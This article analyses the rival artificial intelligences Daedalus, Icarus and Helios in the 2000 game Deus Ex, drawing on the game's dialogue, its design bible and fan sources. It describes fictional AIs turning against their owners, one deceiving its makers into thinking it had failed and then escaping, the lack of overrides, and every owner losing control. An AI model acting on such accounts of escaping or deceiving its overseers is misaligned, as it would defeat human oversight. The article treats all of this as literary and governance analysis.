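# Deus Ex and its rival AIs: Daedalus, Icarus and Helios

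## What is Deus Ex, and who is fighting over its world?

*Deus Ex* is a computer game from June 2000, set during a plague in 2052. The player controls JC Denton, an anti-terrorist agent who discovers that a conspiracy runs the agency he works for. In the second half, three artificial intelligences become central to the story. Daedalus is a surveillance system that has turned against its owners, Icarus is the modified copy they deploy to replace it, and Helios is the new AI that forms when the two merge. At the end, the player must choose whether to merge Denton with Helios, bring down the world's communications, or hand power to an old secret society. People still bring up that choice when they argue about AI governance.

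### The game and its makers

Ion Storm's studio in Austin, Texas, made the game, and the British publisher Eidos Interactive paid for it. Warren Spector directed, and Harvey Smith was lead designer. The lead writer was Sheldon Pacotti, a programmer who learned half an hour into his job interview that the studio wanted a writer. Spector had had the idea for the game since the early 1990s. *Postmortem*, his December 2000 account of the project, reprints his first proposal, in which an ex-policeman frees hostages and there is "no huge plot". The conspiracies were added later. In 1997 John Romero, a co-founder of Ion Storm, offered to let Spector make any game he liked with no limit on time or money, as Romero recalls in *Deus Ex at 20*, a 2020 oral history from Rock Paper Shotgun. About six people then spent six months planning the game, and about twenty spent another 28 months building it.

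The player sees the world through Denton's eyes and moves through a series of large locations, such as Liberty Island in New York or a market district in Hong Kong. A typical problem is a locked door with guards nearby. Denton can shoot his way in, sneak round by another entrance, hack the keypad, or find the code in somebody's e-mail. Spector calls the game part immersive simulation, part role-playing game, part first-person shooter and part adventure game. An immersive simulation is a game whose world follows rules consistent enough for players to work out solutions that the designers never planned. Spector admits that this happened less often than the team had hoped because the simulation was too shallow, so the designers built fighting, skill and talking routes past problems by hand.

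The plot is linear. Denton always breaks with his employers and ends up at the same secret base in Nevada. Players decide how he gets there, what happens at the end and, to some extent, who dies on the way.

*Deus Ex* sold solidly at first and kept selling for years, reaching 138,840 copies in the United States by the end of 2000 and more than a million worldwide by April 2009. Reviews averaged 90 out of 100, and the British Academy of Film and Television Arts named it PC game of the year. Critics mostly praised the freedom it gives players, but were cooler about the voice acting. The magazine *Edge* gave the game nine out of ten and liked the opening premise, but thought the science fiction was third-rate by the conclusion, where the AIs feature. The game's reputation has grown since. Spector (2017) reviewed its making for the Game Developers Conference in *Classic Game Postmortem*, and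 in 2020 Rock Paper Shotgun called it the blueprint for a whole genre. When two companies announced a remaster for February 2026, fans disliked the new graphics so much that the publisher withdrew the release date.

### The world of 2052

*Deus Ex* is generally dated to 2052, but the dates in its documents are inconsistent. One briefing places a gun law of 2042 "ten years ago", but other documents carry later dates, and the fan who annotated the game's text files worked out that the action cannot begin before November 2055. The developers had started with 2052 and left the inconsistencies in place, though they don't affect the plot.

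The plague is called the Gray Death. A doctor at the Centers for Disease Control, writing privately to a colleague, expects it to kill up to a tenth of the population, with another three to five per cent dying of secondary infections. The vaccine, Ambrosia, is scarce, and the men who control the supply prefer it that way. In the opening scene, the businessman Bob Page tells an associate, Walton Simons, that he got a senator to help make Simons head of the federal emergency agency by offering the senator, who has the disease, a place on the priority list for the vaccine. Simons worries about riots, but Page would rather let the disease spread because "in the end, they'll beg us to save them."

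Page's company VersaLife makes the virus and holds the plans for the vaccine. The virus began as an aid to nano-augmentation, which strengthens a human body by filling it with microscopic machines. Denton and his brother Paul are the first two agents to have undergone it. According to a surgeon's note, Paul tests positive for the Gray Death but has no symptoms. The annotator takes this to mean that the brothers carry a close relative of the disease in bodies engineered to tolerate it, and this reading fits the rest of the story.

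Denton works for UNATCO, the United Nations Anti-Terrorist Coalition. The UN set it up after a bomb wrecked the Statue of Liberty, and its headquarters are beside the ruin. Its main enemy is the National Secessionist Forces, or NSF, an American militia that grew out of resistance to the gun law. In a UNATCO pamphlet, agent Anna Navarre writes that every citizen of the world must live under surveillance, with cameras at every crossing, computers analysing every call and letter, and electronic money that records each purchase. "We are close to achieving this goal," she adds. The system exists and is called Echelon, and Daedalus is its fourth version.

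Most of UNATCO's staff do not know that it belongs to Majestic 12, a conspiracy with its own troops and laboratories, some of them underneath the cities that UNATCO polices. Majestic 12 broke away from the Illuminati, a much older secret society that used to secretly steer governments and banks and would like to do so again. Page, who leads Majestic 12, dismisses his rivals in the opening scene as "a bunch of pretentious old men playing at running the world."

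By the end, three men matter more than any of these organisations. Page is publicly a philanthropist, and a news bulletin reports that he has given ten million credits to New York's overrun clinics in the spirit of his hero, Thomas Aquinas. (Aquinas is also the name of the communications protocol through which Majestic 12 can read and control network traffic.) In private he looks forward to being crowned king, "or better than kings. Gods." Morgan Everett, whom Denton meets in Paris, speaks for the Illuminati and wants to keep the technology but change the people in charge of it. Tracer Tong is a Hong Kong hacker with friends in the Triads, the city's criminal brotherhoods. He would rather have no central power at all, even if that means a new dark age. Everett and Tong both help Denton against Page, but by the last level they want him to do opposite things.

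### From recruit to fugitive

On Denton's first day at work, the NSF raids Liberty Island and steals a shipment of Ambrosia. He retakes the island and follows the barrels through Manhattan, passing through a warehouse in Hell's Kitchen and tunnels where homeless people live, to a private airfield at LaGuardia. Aboard a plane there, he finds the NSF's leader, Juan Lebedev, and Navarre orders him to kill Lebedev. The player can obey, refuse or shoot Navarre, and the story continues in each case. Austin Grossman, one of the game's writers, told Rock Paper Shotgun that this scene changed his idea of what a story in a game could be. UNATCO's account of itself also starts to lose credibility here, because Paul Denton turns out to have been working for the NSF, having learned that the Gray Death was man-made. Simons responds by activating a kill switch in Paul's body, which leaves him twenty-four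 hours to live.

UNATCO's director, Joseph Manderley, then orders JC to Hong Kong to kill Tong. JC instead goes to see his brother in New York, and Paul sends him to retrieve evidence Paul has compiled: payments of more than 10,000 credits a month to Manderley from companies that Simons controls, proof of UNATCO's part in the Statue bombing, and signs that it was involved in the plague. JC breaks with UNATCO, which attacks the brothers. Simons triggers JC's kill switch as well, and the player's actions determine whether Paul survives. JC ends up in a Majestic 12 prison directly beneath UNATCO's offices.

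### How the story reaches the player

Much of this comes out in conversation, all of it voiced, with a cast that TechRadar's *Deus Ex 20th Anniversary* puts at more than 200 characters. Much also arrives by infolink, the radio implant in Denton's head. UNATCO's doctor, Jaime Reyes, explains in a welcoming e-mail that an operator's voice goes straight to the part of the brain that handles hearing, so nobody nearby can hear it. The machines in Denton's nerves transmit as well as receive, which lets others monitor him. Reyes means it kindly when he writes that if Denton needs help, "someone at HQ probably already knows." Anyone who can break into the channel can also talk to Denton, as the AIs do.

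The rest is text to read in the levels, which are full of e-mails, newspapers, books and datacubes (small electronic notepads). Robin Todd, another of the writers, recalled that the designers scattered these about and the writers filled them in afterwards. Bobbin Threadbare's *Deus Ex*, an illustrated record of one complete playthrough, lists more than three hundred documents, maps and pictures in the order he found them.

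Few of the game's documents explain anything alone. The player can read a warning on a public terminal in New York about tap water after a chlorine spill in the Hudson, and can find elsewhere an extract from a report to the city council arguing that chlorine is mostly harmless. Only an e-mail inside a hidden Majestic 12 laboratory connects the two. In it, Simons approves the city's water-treatment plants as the place to release the disease and compliments his correspondent on the casualty estimates.

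Evidence about the AIs is just as scattered. A routine message in the same laboratory mentions attempts to hack "the main Daedalus system". Several missions later, a French resistance group writes to one of Denton's colleagues that it still cannot identify the "person or persons" using that name. A player who skipped the laboratory's mail has no reason to doubt that Daedalus is human. A notebook on Morpheus, an earlier prototype AI, appears late in the Paris chapters, and an e-mail about the security of Aquinas can be found at the final base.

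Players miss much of this, as Spector intended. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Warren Spector on Deus Ex, 20 years on*, he recalls arguing with colleagues at an earlier company who thought players should be unable to miss anything that was expensive to make. Two people can therefore finish the game with quite different ideas of what Daedalus and Helios are, both consistent with what they saw.

### What counts as evidence

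The main source is the released game, including the lines its characters speak and the texts in its levels. Even these need care, because most of them are somebody's propaganda. The UNATCO handbook presents the agency as fair, just and a protector of liberty. A tabloid reporter, Joe Greene, correctly writes that the Gray Death looks artificial but then blames extraterrestrials, which makes the true part of his story sound mad. Greene later proves to be an informant for the other side. What an AI tells Denton about its own intentions is also part of the game, and it needs the same care because the AI is an interested party.

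The developers' recollections are good evidence of what they meant to do, but weaker evidence of what they did. The design bible is weaker still, since it describes a game that kept changing, and a fact that appears only there may not be true of the released game. Spector says the design documents ran to 300 pages in March 1998, more than 500 a year later, and 270 after the cuts. The team cut missions on the Moon, in Texas and in the White House. The first proposal for the conspiracy plot doesn't include Bob Page. Its villain is a cabal leader known as Adam, who wants to save the world from itself and will offer mankind a choice between obedience and death. Pacotti told Rock Paper Shotgun that he inherited a story bible with pages for 100 characters, about half of whom reached the game.

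Small discrepancies show how easily this happens. According to an internal guide for the game's testers, which the annotated text of *Deus Ex* reproduces, other characters can see Denton's built-in flashlight. In the finished game they ignore it, although it shines out of his eyes. The Cutting Room Floor's *Conversation Comments* collects notes that the writers left one another in the conversation files, where players never see them. In one that helps explain a scene, a writer points out that a UNATCO technician already doubts the agency because he will defect in the next mission.

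Fan wikis are convenient for names and dates but risky for anything disputed. The Deus Ex Wiki's plot summary is based on the official strategy guide to the 2003 sequel, *Invisible War*. The guide retells the first game's story to bring new players up to date for a sequel that continues from its endings, so it cannot settle what Helios was in the 2000 original.

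## Why did Daedalus turn on the people it worked for?

Morgan Everett of the Illuminati designed Daedalus to replace Echelon III, the United Nations' previous surveillance network. In a conversation that the Deus Ex Wiki transcribes, UNATCO's computer technician, Alex Jacobson, explains to Denton that the authorities could already intercept messages by the terabyte but needed a good way to search them for "subversive content". Jacobson calls this the content-recognition problem. A program can easily find the word "bomb" in a phone call, but to tell a plot from a joke it has to work out what the speaker means. People also misjudge what a speaker means. In a newspaper item in the annotated text of *Deus Ex*, a Portland girl must spend a semester at a boot camp because she told another student that she knew how to make a bomb. Her parents insist that she was discussing a novel she had read for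 school.

Everett had first tried out his approach on Morpheus. For Daedalus he also changed where the software ran. Surveillance "used to be daemon-based", he tells Denton, meaning that it relied on programs that sit in the background on a computer and wait for something to happen. Daedalus is spread far more widely: "a blip of his code runs on every communication device on the planet." At the bottom of every computer screen in the game is a network address that begins with "Daedalus:Global". The wiki's list of these addresses includes the networks of the NSF, the Illuminati and Majestic 12 itself, so Daedalus was in a position to read its owners' mail as well as everyone else's.

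All this traffic also passes through Area 51, the Nevada base where the game ends. Gary Savage, a scientist who used to work there, tells Denton that nobody can use the internet without a machine at the base detecting it. Majestic 12 guarded the system against outsiders. When amateurs tried to break in, its security office changed the door codes and judged the attempts too feeble to need a "prejudicial response", its term for killing somebody. None of the messages in the game show anyone at Majestic 12 worrying about what Daedalus itself might do. Its core was, after all, designed "almost exclusively for collecting data", according to Jacobson, who later works on its code and has to add the means of attacking another program.

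### What Daedalus does after the revolt

Players never see the moment when Daedalus turns, only the effects.

UNATCO's surveillance starts to fail. Sam Carter, who runs the agency's armoury, later tells Denton that UNATCO knew the Daedalus system "had become unreliable, but no one knew why." The wiki goes further, stating that Daedalus locked UNATCO out and left it and its masters blind. Majestic 12 isn't completely blind, because Walton Simons can still warn his agent in Hong Kong that Denton may be on his way there in a stolen helicopter. But the system should be able to find one fugitive among billions of people, and it no longer does. At VersaLife's Hong Kong offices, a guard now does that job, and notes in a log that an unknown visitor "may possibly match" Denton's description.

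By then Daedalus has been recruiting people. It writes to Jock, a pilot and friend of Paul Denton's who is in Hong Kong, and tells him to return to New York at once if he has any loyalty to his friends. It has already arranged clearance for him to take a stealth helicopter from Majestic 12's base above VersaLife. The message also shows that Daedalus cannot establish from intercepted traffic whether "the person you identify as Paul Denton" is alive.

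Silhouette, the French resistance group, also helps. Its members break through UNATCO's security with Carter's assistance, and afterwards they write to thank him. They explain that whoever is using the name Daedalus has given them good reason to think Denton will be "an asset to the cause of freedom." Majestic 12's staff blame the disturbance on Silhouette. After what he calls a failed intrusion, Sherman, the agent in charge of the prison under UNATCO's offices, resets the security grid and gives all the detention cells the same new code.

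Denton is in one of those cells. Daedalus speaks to him through his infolink, gets him out and directs him through the building. Denton can't tell that the speaker isn't a human hacker. Among other things, Daedalus wants him to provide a copy of the data stored in Paul's implants. In a line that The Cutting Room Floor reproduces from the script, labelled "PaulDead", Daedalus reports that it has sent the copy to Tracer Tong, announces "Objective complete" and reads out the code for the exit. In an equally brisk e-mail on his office computer upstairs, Denton can read that the guards are closing in and he must leave.

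Jock flies Denton to Hong Kong, where another e-mail from Daedalus is waiting with the subject line "Required Objectives". It is Daedalus's longest statement of its purposes in the game's written texts. It explains that UNATCO is merely an arm of Majestic 12, which "seeks to use force and intimidation to seize absolute control" and made the Gray Death for that purpose. Denton is immune to the virus and other people are not, so Daedalus tells him to find and destroy the Universal Constructor that built it, a machine that assembles things atom by atom. Daedalus adds, "Your brother has been an aid to me", and says that Denton must now take his place.

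Denton keeps hearing the voice without knowing whose it is. He asks Jacobson to investigate, but Jacobson can offer only gossip from anonymous message boards that the government spent a fortune on Daedalus and then scrapped it because the problem was too hard. When Denton asks whether a resurrected AI is talking in his head, Jacobson says he wishes he knew.

### Everett's explanation

Daedalus turned on Majestic 12 because it had classified the organization as a terrorist group, alongside the NSF and Silhouette. Everett explains this in Paris after Denton works out that Majestic 12 had been using Daedalus for surveillance. Denton suggests that the tool has rebelled, but Everett calls it "more of a pattern-matching error."

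That is a wonderfully dry way of putting it, but it is questionable. The game shows a real matching error elsewhere. A Paris newspaper reports that a military robot with a visual database of thousands of wanted people mistook three friends for terrorists and shot them dead on their way home from a café. A soldier ran to the control station to shut it down, but it went on clicking as it tried to fire its empty gun. Majestic 12, however, has manufactured a plague and is planning to put it into New York's water, so it is hard to say what Daedalus was wrong about.

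A small invented example can test this. The game never reveals the rule Daedalus used, but UNATCO's literature describes features that such a rule could use. The agency's handbook tells recruits that terrorists may see an advantage in harming civilians. Its director, Joseph Manderley, discusses three more features in a pamphlet on threat profiling: symbolic attacks; nuclear, biological and chemical weapons; and encryption that lets groups coordinate smuggling in secret. Suppose a program gives each group one point for each of these four features and lists any group with three or more as terrorist.

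| Feature | NSF | Silhouette | Majestic 12 | UNATCO | Illuminati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills, tortures or threatens unarmed people | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stages symbolic attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Holds a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs a hidden network to escape the law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **2** | **2** |

The points come from events and documents in the game, some of them hostile to the group being scored. The NSF raids Liberty Island, holds hostages in a subway station wired with explosives, and communicates over an encrypted network. Silhouette hijacked the broadcast of the 2050 World Cup to insert satirical commercials, and UNATCO links it to the murders of politicians and journalists. Majestic 12 has the virus, and it gets its point for symbolic attacks from the bombing of the Statue of Liberty,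 in which Paul found evidence of UNATCO's involvement. UNATCO gets the same point and another for its treatment of prisoners, because its own doctor complains to Manderley about a captured NSF soldier with at least seven burns from a riot prod. The Illuminati get one point for arranging their meetings through single-use codes and one for sabotaging an undersea laboratory, where their agent's computer virus turns the defences on the staff.

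The program lists the NSF, Silhouette and Majestic 12, the same groups Everett says Daedalus listed. The cut-off of three was chosen to produce this result, so the match proves nothing about how Daedalus works. It is more interesting to see what happens if someone at Majestic 12 tries to repair the program by adjusting it.

Suppose the four features have non-negative weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The NSF and Silhouette each score *a* + *b* + *d*, while Majestic 12 scores *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. Majestic 12 can never score less than its enemies, because it does everything they do and also has a plague. Raising the cut-off doesn't help, because any cut-off low enough to catch the NSF will also catch Majestic 12. Since the rule describes Majestic 12's own conduct, the only repair that works is to write in an exception, so that the rule lists every group above the cut-off "except Majestic 12".

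Majestic 12 may have had a practical reason for leaving the exception out, though the game does not give one. Most of UNATCO's staff don't know that Majestic 12 exists. UNATCO claims to have identified more than 1,250 terrorist organisations, but it could hardly tell agents to overlook Majestic 12 without revealing the group to them.

Daedalus's behaviour was therefore an "error" only from its owner's point of view. Majestic 12's people used "terrorist" to mean anyone who stood in their way, so the word could never apply to them. Daedalus seems to have taken it literally. The organisation uses a similarly broad standard for individuals. A list found in Paris marks people for smearing and then killing if they have an 85 per cent or higher likelihood of "suspicious or ideologically counterproductive activity", a standard Bob Page would presumably have met himself.

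### Are the Illuminati on the list too?

Denton immediately sees the problem with Everett's story. He asks, "And alongside the Illuminati, right?" and wonders whether Everett can be sure that Daedalus is his ally. Everett doesn't answer, and says what matters is that "it opposes Majestic 12."

In the invented table, the Illuminati score two, one point below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off by a point would add both them and UNATCO to the list. A group's later actions can also raise its score enough to put it on the list. The Illuminati would have scored only one on the day Daedalus made its list, because they attack the undersea laboratory after the revolt.

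UNATCO's files apply the word "terrorist" broadly enough that it could cover the Illuminati. One briefing describes the Templars, supposedly the descendants of the medieval order, who deal in blackmail, extortion and illegal financial schemes. UNATCO admits there is "some debate" about calling them terrorists, since they don't use guns and bombs, but treats them as terrorists anyway. If Daedalus learned the category from examples like this, a secret society of financiers who used to steer governments would easily fit it. Daedalus has also had every chance to find out about the Illuminati, since their computers are on the same network as everyone else's.

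Everett has an obvious interest in not pursuing this question. He wants Daedalus to destroy Majestic 12's intelligence apparatus, after which he wants to rule the world himself. If Daedalus made a mistake, its designer can expect to correct it. But if Daedalus applied its instructions properly, Everett is proposing to give more power to something that may target him next.

### What the classification leaves unexplained

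The classification explains why Daedalus targeted Majestic 12, but not why a program for collecting data began organising a prison break. A search program that finds a terrorist group would ordinarily report it to its users, who in this case were members of the group. At some point Daedalus must have acquired, or been given, the aim of stopping terrorists as well as finding them. The fan site TV Tropes says that Daedalus was "specifically programmed to hunt down terrorist groups" and that its creators qualified as one. The writers quite possibly intended this, but Jacobson mentions only searching messages, and Everett mentions only a classification.

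The Deus Ex Wiki offers a fuller reconstruction in three parts. First, UNATCO corrupted Daedalus's definition of a terrorist by applying the word to people simply for resisting it. Second, Majestic 12's conduct fitted that definition. Third, Daedalus had no overrides, so its programming took precedence over any command. Everett's lines support the second part. The first is plausible, given what UNATCO publishes, though the table shows that Majestic 12 would also qualify under an ordinary definition.

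In the dialogue that the wiki cites, no character mentions overrides. The claim would also make Daedalus an odd exception, because Majestic 12 usually builds in a way to disable its agents and equipment. Simons's e-mails mention kill switches in the Denton brothers and spoken phrases that instantly kill the agents with mechanical limbs, and the stealth helicopters have a remote disabling system. Majestic 12 may have neglected to give Daedalus an override, or it may have had one that didn't work on software running on every device in the world. The game establishes only that Majestic 12 eventually sent Icarus to replace Daedalus.

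Silhouette is a bigger problem for the view that Daedalus was just following a rule. Everett says Daedalus lists Silhouette as a terrorist group, yet Daedalus cooperates with it to free Denton, and relies on Paul, who had been working for the NSF. A program that opposed everything on its list would not do that. Perhaps Daedalus ranks its targets and will use a lesser threat against a greater one, which in the table would mean using a three against a four. Or perhaps it has come to care about something the list doesn't capture. Everett's explanation is the best evidence in the released game about the cause of the revolt, but it describes a much simpler machine than the one that writes to Jock and Denton.

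### The design bible's Daedalus

The developers' design bible, as summarised on the wiki, has a different story. Everett wanted a machine that could predict almost anything, from storms and asteroid collisions to the outbreak of war, and advise the people in power. But Page took over the designs and built Daedalus himself, in laboratories under Mount Weather in Virginia. There were now too many media outlets for Majestic 12 to control by hand, so he wanted a computer that could judge what people were publishing and recommend a response in real time.

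Page didn't intend to make Daedalus self-aware. It became so by accident, as it learned and rewrote itself faster than anyone could follow. It then discovered from Majestic 12's files that mankind's hardships were getting worse, even though secret societies were supposedly running the world, and that the Gray Death was man-made. The ruthlessness of the world's leaders struck it as less than human. It set out to trace the virus and find a cure, which brought it into conflict with Majestic 12. Daedalus could talk to Paul, its first human ally, through his infolink and sometimes see through his eyes, and he occasionally glimpsed what was in its databanks.

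This Daedalus is moral, which Everett's need not be. It objects to suffering, and its reasons don't depend on the word "terrorist". From Page's point of view its self-awareness was a malfunction, but its judgement of him was sound. The summary doesn't explain how Daedalus came to care, and learning that people are suffering isn't enough to make a mind want to help them. Majestic 12's leaders had the same files and knew where the plague came from, and they carried on.

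The bible's editors treated it as canon only "whenever possible but not necessarily with religious fervor", and most of this material didn't survive. The team cut Mount Weather, along with a mission there in which Daedalus would have supplied information about the cure. In the released game, Everett says he designed Daedalus, and nobody mentions Page building it. The wiki also lists the earlier partnership with Paul as entirely removed, but that seems to be a mistake, because Daedalus says in the e-mail to Hong Kong that Paul had been helping it. The same e-mail discusses the plague more than anything else. That fits a counter-terrorist program, which would sensibly want to destroy the enemy's weapon, but it would have fit the older character equally well.

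### The strategy guide's Daedalus

Prima's official strategy guide to the first game portrays Daedalus as an outlaw. Its entry, as quoted on the wiki, describes a mysterious and well-respected hacker who never does anything obviously illegal, or at least never gets caught, but who retaliates against anyone trying to restrict access to data. The hacker is actually the world's first wholly autonomous AI. The unnamed organisation that made it succeeded so completely that "their creation managed to convince them that they'd failed... and then escaped." It now lives throughout the global network and believes that information should be free, as one might expect of a creature made of information.

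The project to create Daedalus worked, but Daedalus deceived its makers about that, so it was neither malfunctioning nor obeying them. It also has political views that set it against any organisation that wants to control what people can read. It is harder to judge whether that makes it moral. Daedalus defends a freedom that many of the game's sympathetic characters value, but the entry doesn't mention the plague or anybody's suffering, and Denton would find it difficult to trust a mind that began by lying to its makers.

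The guide fits one piece of dialogue. According to Jacobson's message boards, the project failed and the government scrapped it, which is what outsiders would have heard if Daedalus had fooled its makers. (The wiki's editors treat the failure as a cover story.) But the rest of the released game counts against the guide's account. Everett says that Daedalus replaced Echelon III, and Carter remembers it as a system that UNATCO depended on until it became unreliable. Shortly before the revolt, Majestic 12 was still changing passwords to protect Daedalus from hackers. These people were using Daedalus every day, while it read their mail, and had not written it off as a failure.

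## How did Daedalus and Icarus become Helios?

After Daedalus classified Majestic 12 as a terrorist group, Bob Page deployed a replacement called Icarus. In a conversation transcribed on the Deus Ex Wiki, Sam Carter tells Denton that Icarus was "the same system with a few modifications". The modifications supposedly made it more stable and easier to control, but Carter doesn't explain what they were.

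According to the wiki's chronology, Icarus comes online after Denton has returned from Hong Kong to New York to find a ship carrying the virus. It spreads through the network, steadily taking over Daedalus's systems, and UNATCO and Majestic 12 can watch the world again. The e-mails and orders in the annotated text of *Deus Ex* partly support this. Earlier, the agent Gunther Hermann had searched Hong Kong for Denton and found him gone. Now one of Walton Simons's officials warns an agent in Paris that Denton may be coming to ally himself with the surviving Illuminati, as he does. But Simons still has to go through transaction records from a Paris cathedral to work out that Denton has joined Everett and Daedalus.

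The names come from Greek myth. Daedalus was an inventor who made wings of feathers and wax for himself and his son Icarus, but Icarus flew too close to the sun and the wax melted. Helios is the god of the sun.

### How Icarus makes itself known

The first trace of Icarus is a fault in one of Daedalus's messages to Denton: "Incorrect inform -- ps -al || attach. Streets clear. No danger." In Unix, a family of operating systems, "ps -al" lists the programs running on a machine, and "||" means "if that fails, do this instead". Attaching to a running program means taking hold of it from outside, usually to inspect or change it. Icarus seems to have found Daedalus and to be seizing it mid-sentence.

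The developers confirmed the reference to Unix, but The Cutting Room Floor reproduces a more tentative note by a writer, who thought "ps -al" might be static and "attach" might be the faint voice of Icarus. Players of the released game hear no second voice. If the wiki's timing is right, the message is also badly wrong, because UNATCO is about to start searching the area for Denton.

Denton then starts to receive e-mails. One in New York, with the subject line "READ ME", fills his screen with the words "ICARUS IS LOOKING FOR YOU". A computer in Paris displays "ICARUS FOUND YOU!!!", followed by a warning, repeated nine times, to run while he can. Icarus probably wrote the New York message, since it comes from UpNet, the network on which Page and Simons have their accounts. But the wording could also be a warning from someone else, and Icarus would gain little by telling Denton to run unless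 it enjoys frightening people.

Icarus seems to enjoy taunting Denton. When it first speaks, in what the script treats as a phone call to Denton in Paris, it talks of "a New Age" and adds, "Too bad you will not be alive to see it." Icarus has picked up the phrase from its owner, Page, who promises "a new age" in the opening scene. Daedalus, by contrast, mostly talks about objectives and door codes. According to TV Tropes, Icarus also warns Denton that the Illuminati's friendliness is an act. Icarus would benefit if Denton fell out with Everett, but the warning is reasonable, since Everett later urges Denton to kill Page, keep his machinery intact and "rule the world together".

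### Everett's counter-attack

Daedalus is losing to Icarus by the time Denton meets Everett in Paris. Everett first wants to stop Icarus from destroying Daedalus completely, and then to use Daedalus against Majestic 12's intelligence network.

Everett first has to give Daedalus ways to attack, because it can do little except collect data. Tracer Tong sends Alex Jacobson to help, and Everett accepts him with some suspicion. Jacobson adds "memory wipes, thread termination, that kind of thing." A memory wipe would erase what Icarus is holding in a computer's memory, and thread termination would stop its running tasks. The wiki describes the upgraded Daedalus as a worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine.

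Daedalus also needs a way to reach Icarus, and Everett thinks the American military network, Milnet, will provide one. He doesn't explain why the ordinary internet won't do, but presumably it is because Icarus runs at Area 51, a military base. Gary Savage's group, X-51, has a suitable connection at Vandenberg, a former air force base in California. Its members are scientists who left Majestic 12's laboratories at Area 51. They have also nearly finished a Universal Constructor, which Everett needs to make a cure for the Gray Death, so he can send Denton to Vandenberg for both.

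Majestic 12 sends soldiers to attack Vandenberg. Carla Brown, one of Savage's colleagues, detects them on sensors meant for earth tremors and expects them within the hour. She is relying on robots that a "mysterious benefactor" has sent from Hong Kong. Denton helps to drive the attackers off, then asks Savage for the Milnet connection. Savage has only a vague idea of what it is for, but remembers Everett mentioning an artificial intelligence and "something called Icarus and Daedalus". Denton replies that an attack is under way and that he will explain later.

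Denton connects the two AIs, with Daedalus running through his infolink. Daedalus merges with Icarus instead of destroying it. In a conversation file named "HeliosBorn", Daedalus begins, "I am..." The writers wanted the next two lines to break up into static as the programs joined, but the released game leaves the static out. Denton then tells Carter that Everett "just had me connect two Echelon AI's together." Carter thinks it sounds as if Everett was trying to gain power and it backfired.

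### Page had been listening

Page explains to Denton what went wrong: "You forgot about the Aquinas Protocol. I was listening to Daedalus all along, waiting..."

Page had presented Aquinas to the press as a replacement for the internet's mix of older protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data. It had reportedly taken almost five years and more than a billion credits to develop. He thanked the National Security Agency for its trust and announced that nearly all the world's internet traffic would run on Aquinas from noon that day. Aquinas would also make bandwidth practically free, so nobody had much reason to refuse it.

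An engineer called Jim Macdonald describes a weakness in Aquinas in an e-mail that Denton can find at Area 51. Computers send a message as a series of small packets, each with a header containing technical information. Macdonald noticed that somebody could combine certain offsets from the headers of successive packets to produce a key. With that key they could read everything Aquinas carried, and even rewrite messages in transit. Macdonald takes this for a mistake and wonders whether to tell Page, hoping to "get some points" for spotting it.

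Page claims he only listened. The scattered pieces of Daedalus could hardly work together without using the network, so listening could have let him follow Everett's preparations and change Icarus to meet them. When Simons reports that Denton is working with Everett and Daedalus, Page tells him not to worry, because he has made improvements to Icarus "that might surprise even Everett."

Everett had more reason than most people to foresee what happened. He had already written to his ally Beth DuClare that they must stop using the internet and discuss their business face to face, because the protocols introduced by Page, his former protégé, were "crude, but effective". Yet he staked his plan on Daedalus, a program that ran on the same network. Savage says he doesn't know "what Everett was expecting to accomplish." In Everett's defence, he couldn't deal with Daedalus offline, and Icarus would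 soon have destroyed it if he had done nothing.

Page certainly set a trap, but it is less clear that he planned the merger, which the wiki states went "just as Page intended". He can't have been listening from the beginning, or he would have known that Daedalus had sent Denton to destroy the Universal Constructor in Hong Kong, and would have protected it. In the e-mail about his improvements, he also orders Simons to shut Vandenberg down before Savage can activate the new constructor. If the soldiers had succeeded, Daedalus would have lost its route into Milnet and might never have met Icarus there. Page may have expected Icarus to win, then decided that absorbing Daedalus was even better.

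### Why Page thinks he has won

Page now has one surveillance system, run from his own base, instead of two that are fighting each other. The internet has run through Area 51 since the 2030s, according to Carter, and the routers for Aquinas are there too. Helios controls security robots in the base and maintains an archive that a worker named Julia briefly breaks into. She finds files and messages going back almost a hundred years, including "names of things I've only heard people whisper about as rumors."

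Page intends to connect himself to Helios rather than give it orders from a keyboard. His body already contains the same kind of microscopic machines as Denton's, and he tells Denton, "You were just a prototype". A technician, Sandy Prinsloo, says the connection will go live after another five or six hours of tests. Page has asked for four fusion generators to power it, though any one could probably run the whole complex for a month. Prinsloo isn't sure that connecting him is "such a good idea" but defers to the doctors.

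Helios wants to merge with Denton instead, and starts by giving away Page's passwords. Page has told the sergeant guarding the Aquinas equipment to let "NO ONE" touch the routers until he gives the word. According to a walkthrough by the games site GameBanshee, Helios gives Denton the logins for the security computer ("page" and "uberalles") and the main router ("icarus" and "panopticon"). (A panopticon is a prison in which the inmates can never tell whether a guard is watching them.) Helios still needs a person to do the physical work, so Denton has to press buttons in the router room and release locks on the uplink.

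Helios doesn't always side with Denton against Page. *Deus Ex*, a player's diary on the site Pix's Origin Adventures, describes an attempt to kill Page by shutting down his four generators. After the player shut down the second one, Helios sent security robots to attack him. The designers may just have wanted a harder level, but Helios also has a reason within the story. Killing Page this way is Everett's plan, and it would leave the Illuminati in charge of the base where Helios runs. Helios wants Denton as a partner and may see little advantage in exchanging one human owner for another.

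The developers had considered letting Page succeed. Spector recalled wanting a fourth ending in which Denton sided with Majestic 12, which the Deus Ex Wiki takes to mean that Page would have merged with Helios. The team dropped this ending for lack of time, but Page still offers Denton total control of Europe in the released game. Helios's preference for Denton might therefore not have protected it if Denton had chosen to help Page.

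By this stage, everyone who has tried to use one of these AIs has lost it. Majestic 12 lost Daedalus when it rebelled. Everett armed Daedalus, then lost it through the connection that was supposed to save it. Page kept Icarus obedient for a while, but then let it merge with a program he already knew he couldn't control, and the resulting AI, Helios, refused to obey him. Both men focused on making their AI stronger than its rival, but neither seems to have asked whether he would still control it afterwards.

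### What Helios takes from Daedalus and Icarus

The game reveals very little about how the two AIs became Helios. The most direct evidence is Carter's answer when Denton tells him that Page seemed to think he had won. Carter says "Perhaps", but bets that "if components of Daedalus are still active", Page's control is "less than absolute." He turns out to be right about Page's control, which makes his guess about Daedalus more plausible but doesn't prove it, since Helios could have rejected Page for another reason.

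Helios may have kept Daedalus's classification of Majestic 12. That would explain why it won't join with Page, but not why it sends robots to stop Denton from killing him. The fan-written TV Tropes entry says instead that Helios exists to run the world efficiently and soon realised that Page, a self-obsessed psychopath, would get in the way.

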